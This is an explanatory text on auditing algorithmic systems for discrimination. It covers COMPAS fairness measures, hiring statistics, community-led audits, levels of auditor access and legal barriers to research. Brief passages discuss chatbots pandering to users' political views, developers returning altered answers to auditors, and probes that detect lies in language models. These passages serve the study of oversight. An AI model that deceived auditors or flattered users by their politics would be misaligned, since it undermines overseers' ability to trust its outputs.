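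According to *Five views on the foundations of data science*, Birhane objects to the idea of "fixing" bias because it assumes there is a single correct answer for the data scientist to find. Searching for bias, trying to remove it and simply modelling the data are all choices that reflect values, and she does not think data scientists should make them alone.

In the health-care case, a better target would rank patients more fairly, but it would not change why hospitals spend less on Black patients. *Precision justice* discusses the sociologist Ruha Benjamin's response to the study. She wants tools that evaluate how institutions produce risk instead of scoring individuals for it. An auditor who followed that advice would investigate why patients could not get appointments or did not trust their doctors. The audit might then focus mainly on the hospital rather than the software.

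The history of discrimination testing supports part of this argument. Vecchione and colleagues point out that a test usually captures one decision at one moment. They cite an analysis of more than 100 field studies of racial discrimination in hiring, of which only 13 followed applicants to a job offer. Most stopped at the interview invitation, although substantial further discrimination happens afterwards. Auditors can't readily test jobs that people fill through friends and contacts. They also tend to miss the harm that small disadvantages add up to over a lifetime, because each test covers a single job search or credit application.

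Vecchione and colleagues recommend that auditors combine statistics with accounts from the people affected. For example, Joy Buolamwini, one of the researchers behind *Gender Shades*, described how face recognition software did not detect her face until she put on a white mask. Vecchione and colleagues also want auditors to work with affected communities, who may find evidence against a particular employer or landlord more useful than an average across society.

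Ragnedda and Ruiu's 2026 proposal turns some of these concerns into questions for an audit. They argue that a test which begins after an institution has chosen a system's objective may simply certify an unjust policy. They would add a "power test" with four questions:

- Who defined the problem, and what alternatives did they consider, including not using AI?
- Who controls the data, the model and the infrastructure?
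- Who receives the benefits and who bears the errors?
- Who can contest a decision and get it corrected?

Answering the opening question would require naming any proxy, such as cost, and explaining why it represents the real goal. The question about benefits covers harms that error rates leave out. For instance, a welfare agency might save money with a new system by leaving claimants to gather more documents and pay for their own appeals. Ragnedda and Ruiu would count those burdens as part of the system's performance.

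An obvious objection is that auditors should not decide public policy. Ragnedda and Ruiu agree, but they reply that whoever set the objective has already made a policy choice, and the auditor's job is to make that choice visible and identify who is responsible for it. This seems a good answer as far as it goes. The harder problem is that the four questions have no pass mark, so an organisation could answer them all in full and change nothing. In 2023 the AI Now Institute made a similar complaint about broader "socio-technical" evaluations, which it found prone to vague benchmarks. It also criticised purely technical audits. It cites the question of whether a system would be just even if it did its task perfectly, and worries that a focus on auditing keeps people from asking it.

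### Why measured gaps still matter

Courts, regulators and companies find it easier to act on a measured gap than on a general account of injustice. US law recognises both "disparate treatment", in which a decision takes a protected characteristic such as race into account, and "disparate impact", in which a seemingly neutral process produces unequal results. Auditors can look for evidence of either. For hiring, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission provides a numerical threshold, the four-fifths rule, but there is no equivalent for how much say patients should have in the design of a hospital's software.

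Regulators also do better when they define what they are testing for. The AI Now Institute contrasts open-ended audits with narrower inspections, such as the Australian competition regulator's examination of the travel website Trivago. In these inspections, regulators asked whether a company had broken a clearly stated standard, and they typically also considered other evidence about the context.

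St Johns argues in *Against Relationality* that giving up on statistics would hurt the people Birhane wants to help. Without statistics, she writes, nobody could show that Black women have the highest rate of pregnancy complications. She also warns that "lived experience" doesn't belong to one political side. Different groups have competing experiences and interests, and conservative thinkers have appealed to it as readily as progressive ones.

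Auditors can give priority to the people a system harms and still use statistics to measure what it does to them. The health-care study needed both statistics and a willingness to question the software's objective. The manufacturer acted on a difference in illness that it could reproduce in its own data, but the researchers would have missed that difference if they had checked only how well the software predicted cost. Auditors risk testing only for wrongs that already have an accepted measure, and then treating a good result as evidence that nothing else is wrong.

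### Letting affected people choose the question

The people a system affects often know about problems that would not occur to an auditor. The student who complained about Zoom posted pictures of the two colleagues on Twitter, and Twitter's automatic cropping repeatedly showed only the white face in the preview. Other users tried their own pictures and got similar results. Twitter had already internally audited the cropping system for bias. After the complaints, it announced it would look at the system again and give users more control over previews.

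The Eticas Foundation, an auditing organisation, has developed a more deliberate method. *Community-led AI Audits*, by Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum, describes how auditors and affected people plan an audit together. The auditors first listen to people's experiences. Both groups then choose a system based on how many people it affects, how badly, and whether they can get evidence about it. Next they map everyone involved, because the user of a system is often not the person it harms. For example, a personnel officer uses CV-screening software, but the applicants bear the consequences.

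The auditors then check what data they can legally obtain, and the group agrees on the research questions and methods. Community members may help design experiments, donate their own data or give interviews. They also help interpret the results and write the recommendations. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues advise deciding early what the community wants to do with the findings, since a lawsuit and a campaign may need different evidence.

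Eticas used this approach to audit RisCanvi, a system that estimates how likely prisoners in Catalonia are to reoffend. There was little public data on how the system worked or what effects it had, so Eticas worked with Irídia, an organisation that defends prisoners' rights. Irídia found people to interview, built trust with them and conducted the interviews. The interviewees included prisoners, a person who validated the system's results, and psychologists and social educators whose assessments the system used. In a separate statistical analysis, Eticas used proxy data to study how well the system predicted reoffending.

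Eticas's audit, published in 2024, found that prisoners were the least aware that the system existed and were poorly placed to defend their rights. Prison staff said they did not know how it worked and did not feel able to contradict its risk estimates. Eticas also judged the system's results "dubious" and found that the people who dealt with it did not trust it.

A comparison of error rates between groups would not have revealed that prisoners did not know about the system, or that staff felt unable to overrule it. Both facts affect whether anyone could correct a mistake. People who agree to be interviewed through a prisoners' rights group may differ from other prisoners and staff, so the findings are good evidence that the problem exists but can't show how common it is.

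The case also shows a problem with community leadership. People can't ask for an audit of a system they have never heard of, so an organisation such as Irídia has to act for them. Such an organisation may know a community well without representing everyone in it, which is a practical form of St Johns's worry about competing interests.

Vecchione and colleagues suggest a division of labour that deals with some of these problems. Community members report what they have seen, and researchers then test those suspicions systematically.

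## Choosing a measure and collecting enough cases

Auditors need a measure that would reveal the injustice they suspect, and enough cases to tell a real disparity from chance. The choice of measure can change whether they find a system fair. In 2016, ProPublica and Northpointe, the company that developed the COMPAS reoffending scores, reached opposite conclusions about whether the scores were fair to Black defendants, largely because they used different measures.

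### Five measures from one table

COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10. ProPublica described its method for analyzing these scores in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Its journalists filed a public records request for the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, then searched criminal records for new arrests. They treated any score above 4 as high because, according to Northpointe's own guide, supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, excluding traffic tickets and some other minor offences.

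| | Low score, no new arrest | High score, no new arrest | Low score, new arrest | High score, new arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 990 | 805 | 532 | 1,369 | 3,696 |
| White defendants | 1,139 | 349 | 461 | 505 | 2,454 |

An auditor can calculate five common measures from these counts:

- The *selection rate* is the share of a group that receives the favourable outcome, which here is a low score. It was 41% for Black defendants (990 plus 532, out of 3,696) and 65% for white defendants.
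- The *impact ratio* is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. For Black defendants it was 0.63.
- The *false positive rate* looks only at people for whom the predicted event does not happen, and gives the share wrongly flagged. Of the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest, 805 had a high score, or 45%. The rate for white defendants was 23%.
- The *false negative rate* looks only at people for whom the event does happen, and gives the share the software missed. It was 28% for Black defendants (532 of 1,901) and 48% for white defendants.
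- *Precision* looks only at the people flagged, and gives the share for whom the event happens. It was 63% for Black defendants (1,369 of 2,174) and 59% for white defendants.

The counts also give each group's *base rate*, or how common the event is in that group. In these records, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were arrested again.

### The COMPAS dispute

ProPublica based its charge of bias on the two error rates. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a high score, and white reoffenders were much more likely than Black ones to have a low score.

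Northpointe replied that the right test was precision, and that a high score meant about the same thing whatever the defendant's race. ProPublica's own tables showed similar precision for the two groups. Other critics made a similar point about *calibration*, which requires people with the same score to reoffend at the same rate in every group. COMPAS roughly met that standard too.

The two sides used measures based on different groups of people. Precision is the share of high scorers who reoffended, which is what a judge reading the score wants to know. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders who had high scores. ProPublica made this point in its answer to the company, saying that the scores might serve judges well but looked very different to defendants wrongly classified as future criminals.

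Some critics thought ProPublica had set the cut-off for a high score too low. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, tried other cut-offs and found large gaps in the error rates at all the plausible ones. She also checked whether criminal history explained the gap. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Adjusting for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge reduced this to 1.7 times, so those factors account for only part of the gap.

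*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had made a mistake with the cut-off date for including people, which left too many reoffenders in its dataset. The overall reoffending rate should have been 36.2%, not 45.1%. The mistake hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated only among non-reoffenders or only among reoffenders. It does change precision, which depends on both groups. If the error rates stay as ProPublica reported them, correcting the reoffending rate lowers overall precision from 61% to about 52%. The mistake therefore affects ProPublica's main finding less than it affects the precision figures that support Northpointe's reply.

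### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova showed that if two groups have different base rates, a score that is equally precise for both cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates across them. Northpointe therefore could not have satisfied both sides by adjusting its software slightly.

The proof needs only a little algebra. Take a group of N people with base rate p, so that pN of them reoffend. Write FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) for precision. The software correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) people. Precision fixes how many wrong flags come with each correct one: at a precision of 0.6, there are four wrong flags for every six correct ones. In general there are (1 − PPV)/PPV. Multiplying the two gives the number of people wrongly flagged, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the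 false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool has a precision of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.35 for each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 500 people reoffend. The tool flags 325 of them, along with about 217 of the 500 who do not reoffend, so the false positive rate is about 43%. In the second group, 300 people reoffend. The tool flags 195 of them and 130 of the other 700, so the false positive rate is about 19%. Although the precision and false negative rate are the same for both groups, people who do not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged if they belong to the first group.

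A developer can choose which of the three measures to leave unequal. Chouldechova estimates that keeping precision equal while lowering the Black false positive rate to the white rate would mean missing around 70% of Black reoffenders instead of 28%. She thinks letting precision differ may be better in some cases, for example by setting a different cut-off for each group. The differences in precision can be quite small. But a court that set cut-offs by race could be accused of disparate treatment, because it would be taking race into account.

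Better software would not remove the conflict unless it predicted perfectly. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores rather than yes-or-no flags. Their three conditions were calibration within each group, equal average scores across the two groups for people who do reoffend, and equal average scores across the groups for those who don't. A scoring method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The proof applies to any method of scoring, including risk estimates by human judges.

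For almost any risk score, an auditor can find a measure on which it looks unfair, and the audited party can usually find another on which it looks fair.

### Which errors matter, and to whom

The best way to choose a measure is to consider what a mistake does to the person it affects. Chouldechova works through a simple sentencing rule in which a high score brings the maximum penalty and a low score the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference in average penalty between two groups equals the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a high score added a year in prison, ProPublica's figures would imply that, among defendants who would not reoffend, Black defendants spent about two and a half months longer in prison, on average, than white defendants. There is a strong case for prioritizing the false positive rate when a score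 is used this way.

When a high score brings help, the false negative rate matters more than the false positive rate. In the hospital programme that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, patients flagged by mistake got some extra nursing, but those missed by mistake went without care.

Unequal precision can also be unjust. ProPublica estimated that 47.5% of women with a high COMPAS score reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. A judge who reads the score the same way for everyone will therefore overestimate women's risk of reoffending. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

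Auditors should choose their main measure before they see the results, because otherwise they can pick whichever one gives the answer they expected. They should also publish the full counts. ProPublica did, which is why its critics could calculate the measures they preferred.

All the error rates are calculated as if the records showed what happened. COMPAS is supposed to predict reoffending, but the records show arrests. In the FBI figures that Chouldechova cites, police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some defendants counted as wrongly flagged may have reoffended without being caught. If police catch offenders at different rates in different groups, comparing their error rates may be misleading.

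Suppose 40% of people in each of two groups reoffend, but police catch three-quarters of the reoffenders in one group and half in the other. The recorded reoffending rates will be 30% and 20%. Software trained on these records will learn a difference in behaviour that does not exist, and an audit that checks the software against the same records will count that false difference as accurate. The records can also get worse over time. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes how police who pay extra attention to a neighbourhood record more crime there, even if its real crime level is average.

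Auditors can partly check for this by repeating the analysis with an outcome that depends less on police discretion. ProPublica repeated its analysis for violent crime and found that Black defendants were again about twice as likely to be wrongly flagged. This makes it less likely that arrests for petty offences explain the result. Arrest data are still incomplete, however, because police leave more than half of violent crimes unsolved.

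Workplace outcomes have similar problems. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes an employer who defines a good employee as someone who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background tend to live further from work and depend on unreliable transport, they will look like worse employees even if they do better work. An audit that calculated error rates from the lateness record would count the software's predictions as correct whenever they matched that record, even when it misrepresented how well someone worked.

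### The four-fifths rule and the z-test

Auditors of hiring systems rarely have the outcome data needed to calculate error rates, so they usually compare selection rates instead. Under the four-fifths rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013), US agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. New York City's law on hiring software also uses the impact ratio.

The four-fifths rule ignores how many people applied. If an employer selects 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the impact ratio is 0.6, but selecting one more woman would raise it to 0.8. Auditors therefore add a significance test. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) applied both to about 4 million applications that employers had screened with software from pymetrics. It counted adverse impact only if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and a two-sample z-test gave a statistic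 of at least 1.96.

The z-test compares the gap between two selection rates with the size of gap that chance tends to produce:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[q(1 − q)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and q is the selection rate for both groups combined. If the software really selected both groups at the same rate, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 5% of the time. For the 10 men and 10 women, z is only 0.9.

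The z-test has the opposite weakness, because in a large sample it can flag a very small gap. With 20,000 applicants in each group, selection rates of 50% and 48.5% give a z of 3, which would rarely happen by chance. Yet the impact ratio is 0.97, and few people would call that gap serious. Requiring both tests to flag a gap filters out gaps that are probably due to chance and gaps that are real but tiny.

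The four-fifths rule can miss large differences in rejection rates. Suppose software passes 95% of white applicants and 80% of Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.84, which satisfies the rule, but the software rejects Black applicants four times as often as white applicants. When most people pass, auditors should compare rejection rates too.

The rule's official standing in the United States is now in doubt. It is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Justice Department called unlawful and unconstitutional in a legal opinion of 9 June 2026. The department argued that the guidelines encourage employers to make decisions based on race. The federal government's personnel office, OPM, then removed references to the guidelines from its own rules. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) planned to rescind its interpretive guidelines in November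 2026, effective January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review.

The civil rights statute remains in force, and individuals and state agencies can still sue under it over disparate impact. The arithmetic is also unchanged. But an auditor who cites the four-fifths rule should present it as a rule of thumb and explain why 0.8 is a sensible threshold for the system being audited.

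### How many cases an audit needs

Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women. The impact ratio is 0.8, the rule's threshold. Under the formula, z reaches 1.96 with about 190 male and 190 female applicants. With 100 of each, z is only 1.4.

Even 190 people per group is too few for an auditor planning a test. Samples vary, so a tool with a true gap of 10 percentage points might show a gap of 8 in one sample and 12 in another. With 190 people per group, the observed gap falls short of significance about half the time, and the auditor misses a real difference. The auditor needs about 390 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting it. Researchers call this chance the test's *power*, and 80% is a common target.

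Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many people. Auditors should therefore decide in advance how small a gap would still matter, then work out whether they can get enough cases to detect it.

Extra cases from the larger group help only a little. Even if the tool had screened an unlimited number of men, the auditor would still need about 96 women to reach a z of 1.96. A company with a million records can therefore have too little evidence about the group most at risk.

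Estimating error rates takes more records than estimating selection rates, because each error rate is calculated from only part of the data. If 30% of a group reoffends, an auditor who wants 190 reoffenders for a comparison of false negative rates needs the records of more than 600 people from that group.

An audit that finds no significant gap has not shown that the system is fair. If an audit of 100 men and 100 women observes rates of 50% for men and 40% for women, the data are compatible with anything from a gap of about 24 points against women to one of 4 points against men. Reporting that range is much more informative than saying the system "passed".

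### Small and intersecting groups

A system can treat women and Black people fairly on average and still disadvantage Black women. In an extreme example, software selects 60% of Black men and 60% of white women, but only 40% of Black women and 40% of white men. If the four groups are the same size, the selection rate is 50% for men, women, Black applicants and white applicants. An auditor would find the difference only by comparing the four smaller groups.

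Groups defined by several characteristics quickly become small, though. If 10% of 1,000 applicants are Black, 5% are disabled and half are women, and these characteristics are unrelated, the auditor can expect two or three disabled Black women, which is too few to learn much from any statistical test about how the software treats them.

Bommasani and colleagues followed EEOC guidance and excluded any comparison with fewer than 30 applicants who had reported their race. This minimum removes the most extreme results but still allows tests that can detect only very large differences. With 30 people in each group and about 45% selected overall, the groups' selection rates must differ by roughly 25 percentage points for z to reach 1.96.

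Ferrara argues that auditors should adapt the method to the size of the group. For large groups he uses a Wald test, which, like the z-test, divides a gap by its likely sampling error. For small groups he uses Bayesian inference, which combines the available cases with a starting assumption about which rates are plausible to produce a range of likely gaps. He also calculates the smallest gap an auditor could detect with a group of a given size. Smaller gaps fall in a "no-power zone", where the data cannot support a finding of unfairness even if the system is unfair.

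When there are only a few cases, the Bayesian method's result can depend heavily on its starting assumption, so the method does not make up for missing evidence. An auditor can get more cases by collecting records for longer or recruiting more people from the group. Pooling similar jobs also adds cases, but it can hide gaps within individual jobs. If there are still too few cases, it is better to report that the test was inconclusive for disabled Black women and rely on interviews than to leave these women out of the report.

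### Testing many groups at once

An auditor who checks several groups across hundreds of jobs will find gaps even if none are real, because about 1 in 20 comparisons will look significant by chance at the 1.96 threshold. The risk is higher if the auditor compares each group with the one that did best, since that group may have done best by luck.

Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to deal with this. The auditor first calculates a p-value for each comparison, which is the probability of seeing a gap at least that large if there were no true difference. The auditor then ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a threshold that depends on its rank. In a list of 700, the tenth smallest has to be below 10/700 of 0.05, or about 0.0007. The auditor finds the largest p-value that meets its threshold, then reports that result and every result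 with a smaller p-value. On average, no more than about 5% of the reported findings should then be false alarms.

Before the correction, 17.6% of the positions with enough data showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and 6.1% showed it against Hispanic applicants. Afterwards, the figures were 10.6% and 0.8%. Most of the apparent cases against Black applicants remained, but most of those against Hispanic applicants could have been due to chance.

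A correction also makes it easier to miss real discrimination in a particular job. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the uncorrected results may be just as relevant to the EEOC, which can choose which employers to investigate. A false alarm at that stage wastes some time, but an auditor who publicly accuses a named employer should have results that hold up after the correction.

### When nobody recorded race or disability

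All these calculations require the auditor to know which group each person belongs to. ProPublica had the sheriff's office's racial classifications, which may not match how the defendants would have described themselves, and many auditors have even less information about group membership.

In the United States, the records may become scarcer. The EEOC's regulatory agenda includes a proposal to end employers' duty to keep hiring records that allow analysis by race, sex and ethnicity. Separately, the EEOC (2026) has proposed to abolish the reports that employers file on the make-up of their workforce. Private companies with at least 100 employees have filed them since 1966. *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026) reports that the commission approved that proposal by two votes to one and argued that the data are unnecessary for enforcing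 the law. Losing the applicant records would hurt auditors of hiring software more, because the workforce reports do not show who applied or who was rejected.

The simplest substitute is to ask people. Bommasani and colleagues used only self-reported race, and about 62% of applicants had not placed themselves in any of the four racial groups studied. The researchers did not try to guess the race of the rest and had no names to guess from. They expect they undercounted adverse impact, partly because many positions had too few identified applicants to test. That seems likely for the number of affected people, but the selection rates could be too high or too low if people who keep their race private do better or worse than those who disclose it.

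Other auditors infer race. In US lending, analysts often estimate it from a person's surname and address, using census figures on the racial make-up of people with that surname and of the neighbourhood. Some auditors instead use first names or photographs. All of these methods put some people in the wrong group.

Random mistakes in labelling people's groups make a gap between the groups look smaller than it is. Suppose two groups of equal size have selection rates of 50% and 40%, and the method mislabels one person in five. The group labelled as the first then contains 20% of people from the second, so its measured rate falls to 48%, and the other group's rises to 42%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 6, and the impact ratio rises from 0.8 to 0.875. The auditor would need about 530 people per group instead of 190 to reach a z of 1.96.

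Mistakes in inferring people's race can exaggerate a gap if they aren't random. A method that relies on addresses will tend to label Black people in mostly white neighbourhoods as white. If those people are richer than other Black applicants and get loans more often, mislabelling them makes the measured loan rate for Black applicants too low. Auditors can check for this by comparing inferred labels with self-reported ones for a sample of people. They should look at both how common the errors are and whether they are related to the decision.

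Disability is harder to infer. Names and addresses reveal almost nothing about it, the word covers very different conditions, and guessing from medical history or behaviour would be intrusive. Employers are also losing one source of voluntary answers. *US federal*, a bulletin from the law firm DLA Piper, reported that federal contractors had until 21 September 2026 to stop using the standard form on which workers could identify themselves as disabled. An auditor can still recruit disabled people to try the system. This may reveal barriers, such as a timed game that someone cannot play with a screen reader, but it cannot show how often the system has rejected disabled applicants.

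## Getting access and evidence that can be trusted

Once auditors have chosen a measure and worked out how many cases they need, they have to obtain those cases. Most of the evidence belongs to the audited party, which can refuse to share it, attach conditions, or hand over a selection that makes the system look better than it is.

### Levels of access

With *black-box access*, an auditor can send inputs to a system and see its outputs but can't see inside the model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that every audit needs at least this much access because it provides concrete evidence about the system being audited. Auditors can repeat tests easily, use the same method on any kind of model, and try new inputs instead of relying on past decisions.

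*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes three other kinds of access. Grey-box access includes some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an answer. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the intermediate values it calculates for a given input), and lets the auditor retrain the model to see how its behaviour changes. "Outside-the-box" access means information about how the developer built the system and how people use it.

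| Evidence | What auditors can test with it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The system's outputs | Whether similar inputs get different results, and how often the system is wrong on cases with known answers | Why the results differ |
| The scores behind the outputs | The effect of the cut-off, and gaps that a yes or no hides | Whether the score measures the right thing |
| Records of past decisions | Selection rates for real people, and error rates if someone recorded the outcomes | How the system would treat people unlike those in the records |
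| The model's internals | Whether the model represents race or sex, and which part of it produces a fault | How the organisation uses the model |
| Training data | Which groups are missing, and what the developer counted as a correct answer | How the finished system behaves |
| Documents | The system's purpose, and faults the developer already knew about | Whether practice matches the paperwork |
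| Interviews with staff | How people use the results and when they overrule them | How common a problem is |

More technical access is not always more useful. Obermeyer and colleagues found the health-care software's bias without examining its internal workings. They needed medical records to determine how ill patients were, which the model's weights would not have shown.

### Why black-box tests may not be enough

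Casper and colleagues accept that black-box tests are useful but think a rigorous audit needs more. A system has too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter and can miss rare failures.

They also can't examine the system's parts separately. If a chatbot gives no racist answers, the model may be free of the problem, or a filter may be removing its worst answers. The difference matters if another company plans to use the model without the filter.

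A system can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased. A developer who knows the test cases can also change the system's answers to them without fixing the flaw. Asking a language model to explain its decision doesn't solve this, because the explanation often doesn't match how the model reached its answer.

One example in the paper shows what internal access can add. Suppose an auditor suspects that a chatbot panders to users by giving conservatives and liberals different answers. With black-box access, the auditor can compare many answers and report finding no difference. With white-box access, the auditor can also train a second program to guess a user's politics from the chatbot's activations. If the program can't, that is stronger evidence that the chatbot doesn't adjust its answers to the user's politics. An auditor could use the same approach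 for race or sex. A successful guess would prove less, since a model can represent a person's race without using it in a decision.

Information from outside the model helps auditors decide what to test. For instance, if they learn that an unrepresentative group supplied the training data, they can test for the biases that group is likely to have. Documents may also show whether the developer knew about a fault and how it responded.

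These arguments are strongest when an auditor wants to show that a system does *not* discriminate, or to explain why it does, and weaker when the auditor only wants to prove that a disparity exists. The ACLU, for example, needed only outputs to show that Amazon's face recognition made false matches.

Casper and colleagues also worry that black-box audits set a precedent that could lead regulators to accept the level of access companies already offer. Companies have lobbied for this. In 2021 Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs.

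When the paper appeared in January 2024, all publicly known external audits of leading models had been black-box, and auditors had received at most limited documentation. Anthropic has since begun to give a team from METR "employee-like access", according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). That access is meant for assessing the risks of powerful models, however, and nothing comparable exists for most of the software that screens job applicants or scores defendants.

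### Trade secrets and privacy

Companies object that deeper access could leak their secrets. For example, a rival that obtained a model's weights could run the model itself. Anthropic says that some safety information could help malicious actors, and that details of its training and computing power are commercially sensitive. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI also feared that evaluators working inside their offices would take what they learned to competitors. One proposal was to have company employees watch the evaluators work.

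Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can study a model without taking a copy of it. The company can keep the model on its own servers and run the auditors' analyses there. Auditors could develop their tests on a mock model and submit them to run on the real one. They could also work in a secure room at the company, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors visit nuclear sites. Confidentiality agreements and penalties already help protect confidential information in financial auditing. Employees may be a greater leak risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly try to recruit one another's researchers.

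This is a good answer to a blanket refusal, but it doesn't settle every case. Nobody has yet designed a remote system that is both secure and flexible enough for any test an auditor might want to run. Secrecy rules can also prevent publication, as the non-disclosure agreement over HireVue's audit did. A source told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk.

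Privacy is a more serious objection when the evidence is a set of decisions about real people. A job applicant who told an employer about a disability did not agree to tell an auditor. Removing names and addresses reduces the risk, but it also prevents the auditor from inferring race when applicants haven't reported it and from checking the records against another source. Auditors should therefore decide which details they need before they ask for the data.

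### A study of access, data and computing power

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) tested the usual assumption that more access is better, and asked whether more data or computing power could make up for less access.

The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers, programs that sort cases into two classes. Each classifier took five numbers as input, one of which showed which of two groups the case belonged to. Each learned from its own set of 5,000 artificial cases. During training, the researchers penalised some classifiers for treating the groups differently and rewarded others for it, so the gap in treatment between the groups varied widely across classifiers.

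The "fairness gap" here was the difference between a classifier's average predictions for the two groups. The researchers measured the gap for each classifier on 10,000 cases and treated the result as the true answer. They then trained another program, called a probe, on 1,155 of the classifiers to act as the auditor, and tested its estimates on 253 others.

The researchers varied three things:

- *Access.* At the lowest level, the probe saw only the classifier's predictions. It then also got the raw score behind each prediction, followed by the classifier's three hidden layers (the intermediate stages of its calculation), starting with the one nearest the output.
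- *Data.* The probe could use 4, 10, 50 or 100 queries for each estimate.
- *Computing power.* The probe had between 500 and 200,000 adjustable parameters.

More queries and larger probes helped most. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, extra queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. Increasing probe size reduced it by 2 to 10 points, and deeper access by only 1 to 3.

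A fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs contain the information the auditor needs. The difficulty is getting enough of them. In a simple comparison of averages, sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of queries, so an estimate from 100 queries has about a fifth of the error of an estimate from 4.

Computing power helps partly because of the method the researchers used. An auditor who can send thousands of queries can just subtract one average from the other, which takes almost no computing power.

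Access mattered much more in the study's test for altered answers. Goyal and colleagues trained another 1,500 classifiers and simulated a developer who sometimes reported a classifier's response to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. The probe was used to identify which responses were genuine. With only yes-or-no predictions, it did no better than guessing, however much data or computing power it had. A classifier could answer "yes" to either input, so the answer doesn't reveal which one it received.

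The researchers scored the probe on how well it separated altered responses from honest ones, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 is perfect. On average, access to the raw score raised the result by 0.08, and the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added another 0.05, probably because it kept information about the input that later layers had lost. More data helped up to about 100 queries per classifier, but extra computing power rarely did.

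This result qualifies one advantage that Cen and Alur claim for black-box tests, that their results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. The guarantee holds only if the auditor tests the same system that makes decisions about the public.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies could bargain over the three resources. For example, if a company refuses to reveal a model's internals, the auditor could ask for more queries. That trade would suit an auditor who wants to measure a gap in outcomes, but not one who suspects that the company is altering the answers.

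The study is a simulation with tiny classifiers, while software that reads CVs may process thousands of words and contain billions of parameters. The researchers also trained the probe on more than a thousand classifiers with known gaps, whereas an auditor usually has one system and doesn't know its true gap. Their main charts show the best of 64 runs for each combination of resources, so a real auditor might do worse.

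A further test used the probe for lie detection in language models with up to 72 billion parameters. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output provided nearly all the benefit of deeper access. With the most data and access, the probe scored an average of 0.99 on the kind of lie it was trained on but only 0.67 on other kinds. The right mix of resources for one audit may therefore be wrong for another, even of the same model.

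The fairness experiment also covered only one measure. It did not test the value of training data, documents or interviews, so it is no evidence that outputs alone are enough to detect a wrong objective or explain a gap.

### Terms of service and lawsuits

Anyone who can use a public website or app has black-box access to it, but using that access for an audit may break the company's rules. Terms of service often forbid scraping and accounts under false names, the methods behind two of the platform audit designs that Sandvig and colleagues proposed. Housing testers also used invented background stories, but they did not have to accept a contract before speaking to a landlord.

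Sandvig and other researchers challenged the main US computer-crime law because they feared prosecution for using fake profiles to test job sites for discrimination. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge ruled that breaking a website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under that law.

Companies can still close researchers' accounts or sue them. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers studying political advertising with data from volunteers. In 2023 X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had published research critical of the platform, and accused the group of unlawful scraping. A judge dismissed the case in 2024, but a lawsuit can take up a lot of a small organisation's time and money even if the organisation wins.

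Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, describe similar fears among people who test generative AI. Developers' terms of service are meant to deter misuse but can also deter good-faith research. The paper proposes that major developers offer a *safe harbour*, a promise not to take legal action against public-interest safety researchers or suspend their accounts. Some developers already run access programmes for researchers, but the paper argues that these are inadequate because they are underfunded, represent only a limited part of the research community and are not independent of the companies' interests.

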